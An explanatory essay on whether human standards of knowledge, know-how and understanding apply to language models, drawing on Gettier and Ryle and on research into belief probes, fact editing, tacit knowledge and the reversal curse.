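# Knowing, Doing and Understanding: Human Standards Applied to Language Models

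## What it means to say that someone knows, can do, or understands something

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, distinguish knowing that something is the case (propositional knowledge) from knowing how to do something (know-how). Many of them treat understanding as a further achievement that involves seeing how facts depend on one another. Teachers rely on the same distinctions when they mark work. A correct exam answer may mean that a student remembers a fact, can carry out a procedure, or sees why the procedure works, and it is often hard to tell which.

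Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now answer many of the questions that teachers and licensing boards set for people. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about what those answers show, including whether answers that would justify saying a student understands something also justify saying it of a model.

### One student and one formula

A quadratic equation has the form ax² + bx + c = 0, where a is not zero. The quadratic formula gives its solutions:

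x = (−b ± √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a

A teacher might make three different claims about a student who has studied it.

The teacher might say that she knows that the formula is correct. This is a claim about a fact and her relation to it.

A teacher might say that a student knows how to use the quadratic formula. Given x² + 6x + 5 = 0, the student reads off a = 1, b = 6 and c = 5, calculates that b² − 4ac is 16, takes the square root, and gets x = −1 and x = −5.

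Or the teacher might say that she understands why the formula works. It comes from rearranging the equation until x appears only once, inside a square. In the example, she moves the 5 across to get x² + 6x = −5 and adds 9 to both sides. The left side is now (x + 3)² and the right side is 4, so x + 3 must be 2 or −2. The same steps with letters in place of numbers lead to (x + b/2a)² = (b² − 4ac)/4a², and taking square roots gives the formula. Someone who understands these steps also understands where the 4ac comes from.

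A student can have one of these without another. On the first day, the teacher writes the formula on the board and says that it solves every quadratic equation. The student believes this with good reason, but she gets stuck on the example because she puts 6x in place of b. After a month of drill, she can solve twenty equations in a row and still have no idea why the formula contains 4ac. Another student can reproduce the whole derivation but drops minus signs so often that most of her answers are wrong. A third could apply the formula perfectly while suspecting that the teacher invented it as an exercise, in which case she does not know that it is correct, because she does not believe it. Philosophers have long disputed whether know-how can be separated from propositional knowledge in this way, since some hold that knowing how to do something is the same as knowing a fact about a way to do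 it.

### Belief, justification and luck

Philosophers use "believe" to mean accepting something as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes belief as a kind of assent to a proposition. The student can believe that the formula is correct without saying so or thinking about it at the time, so she still believes it while she is eating lunch.

In the traditional analysis, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, a person knows that p if and only if p is true, she believes that p, and she is justified in believing that p. Truth is required because people can believe false things, and justification is required because a true belief can be a lucky guess. Justification means, roughly, having good grounds, such as a trustworthy teacher's word rather than a coin toss.

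In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that someone can meet all three conditions without having knowledge. An older example from Bertrand Russell has the same form as Gettier's and is easier to follow. In the version given in the encyclopedia article *Gettier problem*, Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true, and she has the same justification as anyone who reads a clock, yet most philosophers would deny that she knows the time. If she had looked ten minutes later, she would have formed a false belief in the same way.

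Knowledge is true belief that is justified and not right by luck. This is more a working description than a definition because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, there is no consensus that any of the many attempts to spell out "not right by luck" has succeeded.

### Ability, disposition and being told

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way if certain conditions arise. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. An ability is similar but concerns success. Someone who has the ability to solve quadratic equations would usually solve them if she tried, given a pencil and enough quiet, and she keeps the ability while she sleeps.

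A single success on any kind of test does not prove an ability. A student who makes two sign errors that cancel still writes down the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* repeats an example from Gilbert Ryle, the philosopher who popularized the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. A clown who tumbles on purpose might look much the same to an onlooker as a clumsy person who trips and tumbles, but only the clown employs know-how.

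Philosophers use the word "testimony" for what people learn by being told. Most of what a student knows about distant countries or past centuries came to her this way, as did her first knowledge of the quadratic formula. Testimony works less well for abilities. Suppose a swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and truthfully tells a beginner that this is a way he could swim too. If the beginner believes it, he has learned a true answer to the question of how he could swim, but he might still be unable to swim. Ryle held that "truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated", though philosophers who identify know-how with propositional knowledge have replies to the swimming case.

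Understanding does not pass easily from teacher to student either. A student can hear a derivation from her teacher and believe every line without seeing why one line leads to the next. Philosophers use "grasping" for whatever she still lacks. Understanding is hard to pass on partly because it involves connections, while knowledge can come in isolated pieces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding illustrates this contrast with two examples. A person can know that it is raining just by opening her eyes, with no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. To understand even a spilled cup of coffee, she has to connect it with something else, such as her knee jolting the table.

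The student also can't settle the matter by saying that she gets it now. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt distinguished the feeling of understanding from genuine understanding and argued that a person can have either without the other. Conspiracy theorists, for example, often have a strong feeling of understanding. Teachers therefore look at what students can do to judge whether they understand.

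### Performance as evidence, and performance as the thing itself

A performance can bear on a claim about someone in two ways. It is *evidence* of understanding if it only indicates that the person understands, as a tree's rings indicate its age. It *constitutes* understanding if performing that way is what understanding is, as crossing the finish line first is what winning a race is. When a student answers questions well, we can ask whether her answers are evidence that she understands or are what her understanding consists in.

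*Machine understanding*, a 2026 survey by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, gives an invented example of two computer programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP contains a table of past measurements and returns the entry for the time in question. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On a certain test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right, while EQUATION gets only 76% because its formula leaves out air resistance. Which program understands falling objects better depends on what we mean by "understands".

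A scientist who thinks that test performance constitutes understanding will pick LOOK-UP, while one who thinks that performance is only evidence of understanding can pick EQUATION, because it contains something of the law behind the measurements. They agree about every score but disagree about what understanding is, so further scores on the same test would not resolve their disagreement.

If a different test included a question about a time missing from the table, EQUATION would still produce an answer and LOOK-UP would fail. So someone who holds that understanding consists in what a system can do (an ability-based account) may also prefer EQUATION, provided that the relevant ability covers new cases. On this view too, a test score is only evidence of understanding, because the test includes a few dozen questions and the ability extends to questions that nobody asked. Chen and colleagues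 observe that AI researchers mostly use test scores this way, as signs of something more general. On the rival view, a model-based account, understanding consists in what a system has inside, such as a representation of how the subject is structured.

Real systems can pose the same problem. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Keyon Vafa describes a model that he and his colleagues trained on street directions around Manhattan. It gave accurate directions 99% of the time, but when the researchers tried to reconstruct the map those directions implied, they found invented roads, leaps across Central Park and diagonal routes through a grid of right angles. Vafa concluded that the model had no real conception of Manhattan, which follows if such a conception requires one coherent map. Because the result comes from one model trained on one task, it is weak evidence by itself about what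 larger, general-purpose models contain.

### What a language model is

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start random. During training, a computer feeds data through the network, compares the output with the desired output, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

A language model is a neural network that has learned in this way from large amounts of text. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", each with its own identifying number (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to a token's list,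 so the list for "bat" comes to represent the sporting kind if "baseball" occurred earlier. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write text, the computer selects a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again.

In the first and longest stage of training, a language model is trained to predict the next token of real documents. Nobody programs in the quadratic formula, but if the training text contains thousands of worked equations, training will tend to keep weights that help predict the next line of one. It is not obvious from the training procedure whether those weights amount to a stock of remembered patterns or something closer to the algebra.

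Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and suitable responses, and on the judgments of human raters, who mark which outputs they prefer. They also train many recent models to produce better written chains of reasoning, the intermediate steps that a model generates before its final answer. For the equation above, the chain might list the values of a, b and c, compute 16, and continue from there, much like a student's working. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits techniques of this kind with significant gains, particularly in mathematics, coding and science. Teachers give marks for working because they take it to record how the student reached her answer. Whether a model's written steps do the same is a separate question.

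Researchers track progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for scoring any model, usually with one correct response each. Models have repeatedly reached near-perfect scores sooner than the designers expected, and the designers have responded with harder benchmarks. In 2025, language models performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best mathematics pupils. Its problems are far harder than an ordinary school exercise on quadratics.

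### The dispute about language models

*The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) reports that, until a few years earlier, AI researchers generally agreed that their systems did not understand the data they processed. For example, a face-recognition program did not understand that faces are parts of bodies. Fluent language models changed some researchers' minds. Of the 480 people who responded in a 2022 poll of language-processing researchers, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense.

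Those who attributed understanding to the models pointed to the quality of their text and their benchmark scores. Their opponents held that training on text teaches a model the form of language without its meaning, so that it can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt one. They also warned that people tend to see understanding in any machine that behaves even slightly like a human, a tendency called the Eliza effect after a simple 1960s chatbot.

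Mitchell and Krakauer's survey describes a benchmark for following arguments. Each item gave a short argument and asked which of two statements fitted it. In one item, the argument was that a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life, so felons should be allowed to vote. The statements were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. An early language model called BERT scored close to human level. Researchers then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict which one was correct. When they altered the items to remove this pattern, BERT's performance fell to roughly that of random guessing. People who take such a test generally do not notice patterns like this, so a high score is better evidence that a person can follow the arguments than it was that BERT could.

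Mitchell and Krakauer concluded that tests that measure understanding well in people might not do so in models. They left open whether very large systems of correlations could amount to a new, nonhuman form of understanding. They were writing about systems such as GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT, and their remarks on what models could not yet do are now dated. Their worry about tests does not depend on those remarks, because a more capable model may also be better at finding patterns that the test's designers missed.

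The disagreement has continued, though fewer positions are a plain yes or no. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that these systems often achieve understanding, meaning that they have an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable prediction, but that they generally fall short of the scientific ideal. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding of human beings, which it says language models lack. These two positions are compatible, or nearly so. Keller and Eisenmann think it premature to dismiss understanding in language models and object to treating it as something a system either has at the human level or lacks altogether. Chen and colleagues report that AI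 researchers have not agreed on an account of machine understanding and suggest that people who use different accounts will talk past one another.

The dispute over whether models understand has practical consequences. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, consider a doctor who must decide whether to trust a model's surprising diagnosis. She needs to know whether the model has learned how the disease's causes and symptoms are related or is only repeating medical language. She could judge a human colleague by a few good explanations, because people who can explain a disease can usually also predict its course and notice when something does not fit. Queloz and Beckmann argue that these abilities occur together less reliably in language models, whose outputs come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. If they are right, the same good answer is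 evidence of a wider range of abilities in the colleague than in the model. According to the opposing parity argument, if certain answers show understanding in a student, the same answers show it in a model.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the bar exam, which American law graduates take before they can practice. A high score is good evidence that a person understands the law, because people who score well also tend to have legal knowledge, relevant experience and the ability to handle new cases. They cite a result placing GPT-4, a model from 2023, in the top 10% on the exam. But GPT-4 had never worked in a law office, and its score may not have reflected the ability to handle new cases that the exam is meant to detect. Anyone who infers legal understanding from its score has to explain why the inference still holds without the things that usually support it.

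## Knowing that something is so, and whether a language model knows anything

Teachers usually take a correct answer as a sign that the student knows the fact. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford described a student for whom this is hard to judge. In Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's retelling (*Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, 2011), the student, Jean, feels certain that he knows no English history. When someone asks him for dates, he thinks he is guessing, yet he gets many of them right, including 1603 for the death of Queen Elizabeth I. Surprised, he concludes that he does know some English history. Radford thought it plausible that Jean had known the date without believing that Elizabeth died in 1603. If he was right, the traditional analysis is wrong to make belief a condition of knowledge.

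### Knowing without believing

Most philosophers were not persuaded. David Armstrong and Keith Lehrer denied that Jean's case was a clear one, and Armstrong proposed developing a theory of knowledge and belief from more secure evidence, then seeing what it implied about Jean. Radford replied that perhaps the case was clear. He suspected that philosophers disagreed with him because they had learned the traditional analysis from a narrow range of examples. If so, people without philosophical training should be more willing than philosophers to say that someone like Jean knows but does not believe.

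Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel tested this with a short questionnaire for passersby at the University of Wisconsin at Madison. In their version of the story, Kate has studied the date of Elizabeth's death many times and recited it to a friend a few hours before her exam. When the teacher announces that one minute remains, Kate panics, can't recall the date, decides she has to guess, and writes "1603". Thirty people were asked whether Kate knew that Elizabeth died in 1603, and 87% said yes. Only 37% of another thirty said yes when asked whether she believed it. Across this and four other stories, including one about a driver who forgets that a bridge is closed, 77% attributed knowledge and 41% attributed belief.

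People might avoid "believes" because "knows" is the stronger word and also applies. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel checked this with a version in which Kate writes 1613, which is wrong, so she can't know it. Only 27% said that she believed it, which counts against that explanation. Another result fits their view less well. 77% said that Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603, compared with 37% who said that she believed it. They suggest that some people took "think" to mean something like "guess", but the difference shows how much people's answers depend on the word.

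Rose and Schaffer (2013), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, defended the traditional view by arguing that the examinee does believe the date in the dispositional sense, the sense in which people still believe things they are not thinking about. When they worded their questions to bring out this sense, people's answers fitted the view that knowledge requires belief. The first experiment therefore does not refute that view, and its designers claimed only that the view is not obvious.

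They also sketched an alternative, based on a remark of Ryle's, in which knowing something is a capacity to get it right and believing it is a tendency to act and think accordingly. A juggler may have the capacity to keep six balls in the air even though she usually fails. Kate may likewise have the capacity to produce the right date without a steady tendency to rely on it, provided that "1603" came from what she had learned and was not a real guess.

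David Lewis's analysis of knowledge also allows for such a student. According to *Knowledge, belief, and Anton's Syndrome*, Lewis held that a person knows something if her evidence rules out every relevant situation in which it is false. He also held that any situation she considers reasonably probable is relevant. A student who doubts that the year was 1603 gives some probability to other years. She can still know the date, but only if her evidence rules out those years, which would explain why such cases are rare.

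### Looking for beliefs inside a model

If knowledge does require belief, a model that knows that Paris is the capital of France must believe it. Economists can test a person's beliefs by offering bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model can't collect its winnings and might not care about them. But researchers can inspect every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes.

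Researchers usually use a probe to test whether a language model treats a sentence as true. A probe is a small separate program whose only input is some of the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for saying that a probe has found something like a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires most of the beliefs a probe reads off to be true, at least on subjects where we would expect the model to be well informed. Otherwise those beliefs could not help explain why the model does so well. But a probe can easily be accurate for the wrong reason, because true statements are often also easy to check online or widely accepted. One team trained probes that scored well on statements like "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the test contained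 no negative sentences. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is roughly chance.

*Coherence* requires the beliefs to fit together. A model that believes Paris is in France should disbelieve that it is not, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the belief. Researchers can check this even when nobody knows the answer. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but it must be one or the other, and a model's beliefs should reflect that. Coherence is not enough either, since something that tracks whether most Westerners believe a sentence, rather than whether it is true, could pass the same checks.

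*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works on arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence that language models fail this requirement. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false statements could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the state when it produces text. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella into the rain. Researchers could alter the activations that supposedly mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true so that they mark it as false. If the model then recommends holding a newspaper overhead instead, it was probably using that state as a belief.

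Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, argues that a successful probe shows that information can be recovered from a system, but does not by itself show that the system uses it. A botanist can identify a dry summer from a tree's rings, although the tree does not use the rings as a record of past weather. Claims that a model has beliefs therefore need experiments that change its internal state and measure the effect on its output.

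### Truth, justification and luck

Truth is the easiest condition for a model to meet, because whether Paris is the capital of France does not depend on the model. Developers train models to predict what people would write, and people sometimes write things that are false, but this only means that models will sometimes fail the condition, as people do.

It is harder to decide whether a model's answer is justified. Some philosophers hold that a person is justified only if she has reasons that she could in principle reflect on. A model can produce reasons when asked, but it may have composed them after giving its answer. Other philosophers, called reliabilists, require only that the belief come from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Models seem more likely to meet this standard, since they answer many kinds of factual question correctly most of the time. But reliabilists generally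 still require belief, and they have to say which process they mean. A model might be very reliable on capital cities and poor on the parents of minor actors, so whether a particular answer counts as justified depends on how broadly we describe the process that produced it.

Whether an answer meets the condition about luck also depends on the process that produced it. Alice read the right time from a stopped clock, and a machine can be right in a similar way. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes an image-recognition system that labeled pictures of horses correctly because all the horse pictures in its training data carried a watermark. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the system kept getting them right, but the watermark would not have helped it recognize a horse in a field. A language model's correct answer might likewise depend on an accident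 of wording, and we have to know what produced the answer to find out.

### Tacit knowledge

In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies distinguished three ways in which a system can be related to a rule. It might contain the rule explicitly, as a database contains the entry "Paris is the capital of France". At the other extreme, it might merely conform to the rule. A network that sorts pictures of cats from dogs may conform both to "pointy ears mean cat" and to "slitted pupils mean cat", and its answers alone won't show which it relies on. Davies used "tacit knowledge" for the case in between, in which the system has no written rule but has an internal structure that makes it behave as the rule describes.

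Budding explains his conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". First, we must be able to describe its inputs and outputs as meaning something, which is easy when they are sentences. Second, the network's internal processing must match the pattern in those meanings. If the network has tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is, a single mechanism produces "Paris" in response to both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to". A network that had memorized each sentence separately could give the same answers without meeting this condition. Third, inputs with the same meaning must share some physical property that activates the common mechanism.

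Davies thought that neural networks would fail the third condition, because they represent a word differently in different contexts. The pattern of activity for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee", so the network's representations of sentences about coffee may have nothing in common. Budding replies that the condition is too strict. In a language model, words with similar meanings get similar lists of numbers. She argues that this similarity can replace the identical shared property Davies required, since it steers related sentences toward the same processing.

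A model does not have to process similar inputs in the same way, however, so her case depends on evidence that it does. She takes this evidence from a 2022 study in which Meng and colleagues edited facts in a language model. They first disrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the right answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers, where they then changed the weights so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged, as we would expect if one mechanism produced all the model's sentences about the tower's location. If the model had stored each sentence separately, the edit should have affected only one of them.

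Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over, and others changed unrelated facts. When Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, they found that edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so the tracing method may not show where a fact is stored. The model, GPT-J, was also an early one. Still, the evidence gives a reason to think at least some models do more than conform to the facts they state.

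### The reversal curse

Paraphrases are a fairly easy test, because most of them mention the Eiffel Tower first and ask for the city. A harder test is to give the city and ask for the landmark. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model then gave the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions, but the right description for 0.1% of the names. When the training facts gave the name first and the model was asked for the name, it gave the correct one no higher a probability than a random one. Adding paraphrases of the facts to the training data did not help, nor did adding examples that appeared in both orders.

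They found a similar gap with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the names of those parents, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son. This second experiment is less conclusive, because nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly what text GPT-4 was trained on, and the company may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals. The figures are also for a model from 2023 and do not measure current ones.

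"A is B" and "B is A" are shorthand here. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines a proper reversal as one that uses the inverse relation. "Mary is Tom's mother" implies that Tom is Mary's child, not that Tom is Mary's mother, so a model that does not swap the names in every sentence is behaving correctly.

GPT-4 could reverse a fact without difficulty when the fact was in its prompt, so the failure is not a general inability to reason about such relations. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented family trees. With enough examples, the models learned how "father" and "son" are related and applied this to new names with over 95% accuracy in sentence completion. They could also learn "A is the father of B" and then answer "Who is the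 son of A?", which requires the inverse relation but still goes from A to B. Accuracy dropped substantially when the question went from B to A. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the left-to-right order in which these models learn and write. In their tests, diffusion models, which do not have to produce words from left to right, did not show the failure.

Training on more ordinary text is unlikely to remove the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that it persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts come up rarely, however much text there is. They had more success when they also trained models on text in reverse order, with names kept intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported a gain of about 70 percentage points on one task from a different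 change to the training method.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little sign that a model that can answer in both directions has stored one fact that it can reach from either end. Their models seemed to have learned two separate entries. They used training methods that hide some words and make the model fill them in. On the invented celebrities, ordinary training left accuracy on reversed questions near zero, while two of these methods raised it to 45% and 86%. The improvement disappeared if the model never had to fill in the name that the reversed question asks for. Inside the models, the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. With one of the two methods, a simple probe could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts.

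The probe could detect only simple (linear) relationships, and the models were small, so a more complicated link may exist. If the finding holds up, it limits what Budding's argument can establish. A model might have one mechanism for all the ways of asking who Tom Cruise's mother is and a separate one for asking who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Because Davies defined his central condition relative to a pattern, the model would then have tacit knowledge relative to the narrower pattern, but not relative to the one that includes both kinds of question. The finding bears less directly on Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence standard, because a model could store two sentences far apart and still mark both as true.

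### Storing without knowing

An encyclopedia contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", but nobody thinks the book knows it. Some people think a language model is in the same position. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, and as a result humans are often right about where to find food. Similarly, keeping track of what is true might be a good way to predict text.

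The fact that models get their facts from human writing also doesn't show that they lack knowledge, since students get most of theirs from teachers and books. Wu makes a related point by comparing two systems that have the same map of six connected places. Both can find routes that the mapmaker never thought of, but only one can draw a new map from reports about somewhere else. Using what others have found out is a real ability, even in a system that could not have found it out alone.

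A better objection is that knowing a fact requires the concepts involved. To know what the capital of France is, a person needs some idea of what France is and what a capital is. Budding acknowledges this objection to saying that models have tacit knowledge but sets it aside, so her argument does not show that models know things in the ordinary sense. Whether text alone could supply the concepts depends partly on how words become connected to the world.

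The philosopher Gareth Evans raised a different difficulty: tacit knowledge tends to serve one purpose, while a belief can serve many. Someone who learns that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can also say who Pfeiffer's son is, work out that she is older than him, and guess who might be sitting next to him at a premiere. If a model can produce her name only when given his, it has stored something useful, but less than what we normally mean by knowing that she is his mother. The reversal curse suggests that some of what models learn in training is isolated in this way. The same models often use a fact much more flexibly when it is in the prompt, so the objection applies mainly to facts stored in the weights.

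How much this isolation matters depends on who was right about Radford's student. If knowledge requires belief, and belief requires some consistency in how the information is used, it is doubtful that a model knows a fact when it answers one question about it correctly but fails the reverse. If knowledge is only a capacity to get things right, uneven performance matters less, and GPT-4 may well have known who Tom Cruise's mother was. But Kate would probably have remembered the date once she had calmed down, whereas Berglund and colleagues tried many wordings of the reversed question on GPT-3 and none of them produced the answer.

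## Knowing how to do something

Ryle (1945) argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* that even knowing a fact takes some know-how. He imagined that he had memorized a list of road distances, including the one from Oxford to Henley. If someone told him how far Nettlebed is from Henley and he still couldn't work out how far it is from Oxford, we would say that he no longer knew the distance from Oxford to Henley, although he could recite it. He compared a fact held in this way to a museum's exhibits rather than a workshop's tools. By this standard, GPT-4 was closer to reciting the fact about Tom Cruise's mother than to knowing it, because it could use the fact in only one direction.

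Ryle thought philosophers had the relation between facts and skills backwards when they assumed that doing something intelligently means having the right facts in mind. He called them intellectualists, and "intellectualism" now means the view that know-how is a kind of propositional knowledge. Anti-intellectualists deny this and usually say that know-how is a kind of ability or disposition.

### The chess player and the pupil

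Suppose a strong chess player tells a weak one every rule, tactic and trick she can think of, and he memorizes them. He could recite them all and still play badly. An intellectualist might say that he doesn't *really* know them, and that he would play well if he thought of the right advice at the right moment. Ryle answered that a bad player is unlikely to think of it then. Even if he did by luck, he might not see that it applied, or how to act on it.

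Ryle borrowed his next example from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument, but can't see that the conclusion follows from the premises. Ryle did not say what the argument was, but it could be about quadratic equations. The premises would be that a quadratic equation has no real solutions if b² − 4ac is negative, and that b² − 4ac is −3 for x² + x + 1 = 0. The conclusion would be that x² + x + 1 = 0 has no real solutions.

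Ryle imagined a pupil who accepts an argument's two premises but doesn't see why the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too, but still doesn't see why the conclusion follows. The teacher then adds that if all three statements are true, the conclusion is true, and the pupil accepts that with the same result. The teacher could go on forever, because the pupil lacks the ability to infer the conclusion from the premises, and accepting more facts doesn't give him that ability. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is knowing how to infer, and that people show this knowledge by reasoning well, whether or not they can state the rule.

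An intellectualist can reply that the pupil does not understand the premises, because understanding the word "if" involves being disposed to draw such conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply relies on a controversial theory of meaning. Accepting the reply also means accepting much of Ryle's view, since it makes understanding a sentence partly a matter of what someone can do with it.

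### The regress argument

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, gave a general argument against what he called the intellectualist legend. It has three premises:

1. To do anything intelligently, a person must first consider a proposition about how to do it.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something that people can do intelligently or stupidly.
3. Her action is intelligent only if she considers the proposition intelligently.

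Suppose someone makes an intelligent chess move. The first premise implies that she has already considered a proposition about how to move, and the third implies that she considered it intelligently. But considering it was also something she did, so she must have considered an earlier proposition about how to consider that one, and so on without end. Nobody could ever begin to act intelligently if this were true. Since people do, at least one premise must be false, and Ryle rejected the first. He compared the legend to a world in which all money is borrowed, where nobody could lend any because nobody had any to begin with.

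The regress arises at two points. According to the legend, a man about to rescue someone from drowning might first think of a suitable moral rule. But it takes intelligence to pick out that rule as relevant, rather than a cooking recipe. It also takes intelligence to apply the rule well, because it is too general to cover every detail of his situation.

Ryle accepted that people often plan before they act, but he denied that planning is what makes every intelligent action intelligent. A witty person may be unable to give any recipe for a good joke, and people reasoned well long before Aristotle wrote down rules for doing so.

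Intellectualists have mostly replied that they do not need the first premise either. According to the Stanford entry, Carl Ginet observed in 1975 that someone can open a door automatically by turning the knob and pushing. She acts on her knowledge that this opens the door without putting it into words, even silently. If people can act on propositional knowledge without first considering it, know-how could be propositional knowledge and no regress would begin.

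Ryle's defenders have tried to restate the regress argument without that premise. They suggest that anyone who uses a piece of knowledge must know how to use it. If all know-how is propositional knowledge, this know-how is another piece of knowledge that must be used, and so on. Intellectualists answer that using knowledge is not a separate action that requires its own know-how. If it were, they add, using know-how would also require further know-how, and Ryle would face the same regress.

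That is a fair answer, but some uses of knowledge are more intelligent than others. One driver remembers to check her blind spot when it matters, while another who knows just as much about blind spots forgets. An intellectualist still has to explain what makes the first driver better at using her knowledge.

Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, argues that both sides have misread Ryle. On his reading, Ryle's main question was what makes an action intelligent, and Ryle denied that a mental cause behind the action does. It would therefore not help to say that the cause is a special state of know-how with no propositions in it. Small also denies that Ryle simply equated know-how with ability, and places him between the two camps. Ryle did, however, spend many pages on what kind of ability he meant.

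### Habit and skill

Ryle thought that a skilled person applies standards as well as meeting them. She is ready to notice and correct her mistakes, to repeat and improve on what worked, and to learn from other people's examples. He expected her to perform well as a rule, but not to get everything right. A well-made clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks perfectly, but he did not think that either acts intelligently, because neither applies standards.

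Ryle distinguished skills from habits by whether each performance merely copies the one before or can change the next. An army recruit learns to slope arms (rest a rifle on his shoulder) by repeating the same motions until he could do them in his sleep. Ryle called this kind of teaching drill. Map reading, which nobody can do in his sleep, is taught by what he called training, which includes plenty of drill but also uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgment. Most adults walk down a street out of habit, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark is using a skill, because she tests each step and changes her method when she slips.

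Skills also show in more ways than habits do. Brittle glass shatters when struck, but a hard object resists pressure, makes a sharp noise when struck, hurts anyone who walks into it, and so on. Ryle thought that most interesting human qualities were like hardness in this way. Jane Austen could not convey the pride of the heroine in *Pride and Prejudice* by describing one thing she tended to do, so she showed how the heroine spoke, thought and acted in many situations.

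Seeing a variety of performances helps to tell skill from luck. Suppose a soldier hits the bull's-eye. If he is a good shot, he can get near it again when the wind rises or the target moves, and if he misses, he will probably get closer with each attempt. He can also advise the soldier next to him on how to allow for the wind. None of these alone proves he knows how to shoot, but Ryle thought a modest number of different ones would usually be enough to show that he does. He also held that understanding what another marksman is doing is part of the same know-how.

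### Stanley and Williamson's analysis

In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism with an exact statement of what a person knows when she knows how to do something. Their example was Hannah, who knows how to ride a bicycle. In the version that *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* quotes, this is true in a given context if and only if there is some way w, relevant in that context, such that:

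- Hannah knows that w is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and
- she entertains that proposition under a practical mode of presentation.

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. Their main argument for the first condition comes from grammar. If Marie knows where her piano is, she knows a proposition that answers the question "Where is her piano?", for example that it is in the hall. Sentences about knowing who, when or what to do work the same way. "Marie knows how to play the piano" has the same form, so it should mean that she knows an answer to the question "How could she play the piano?"

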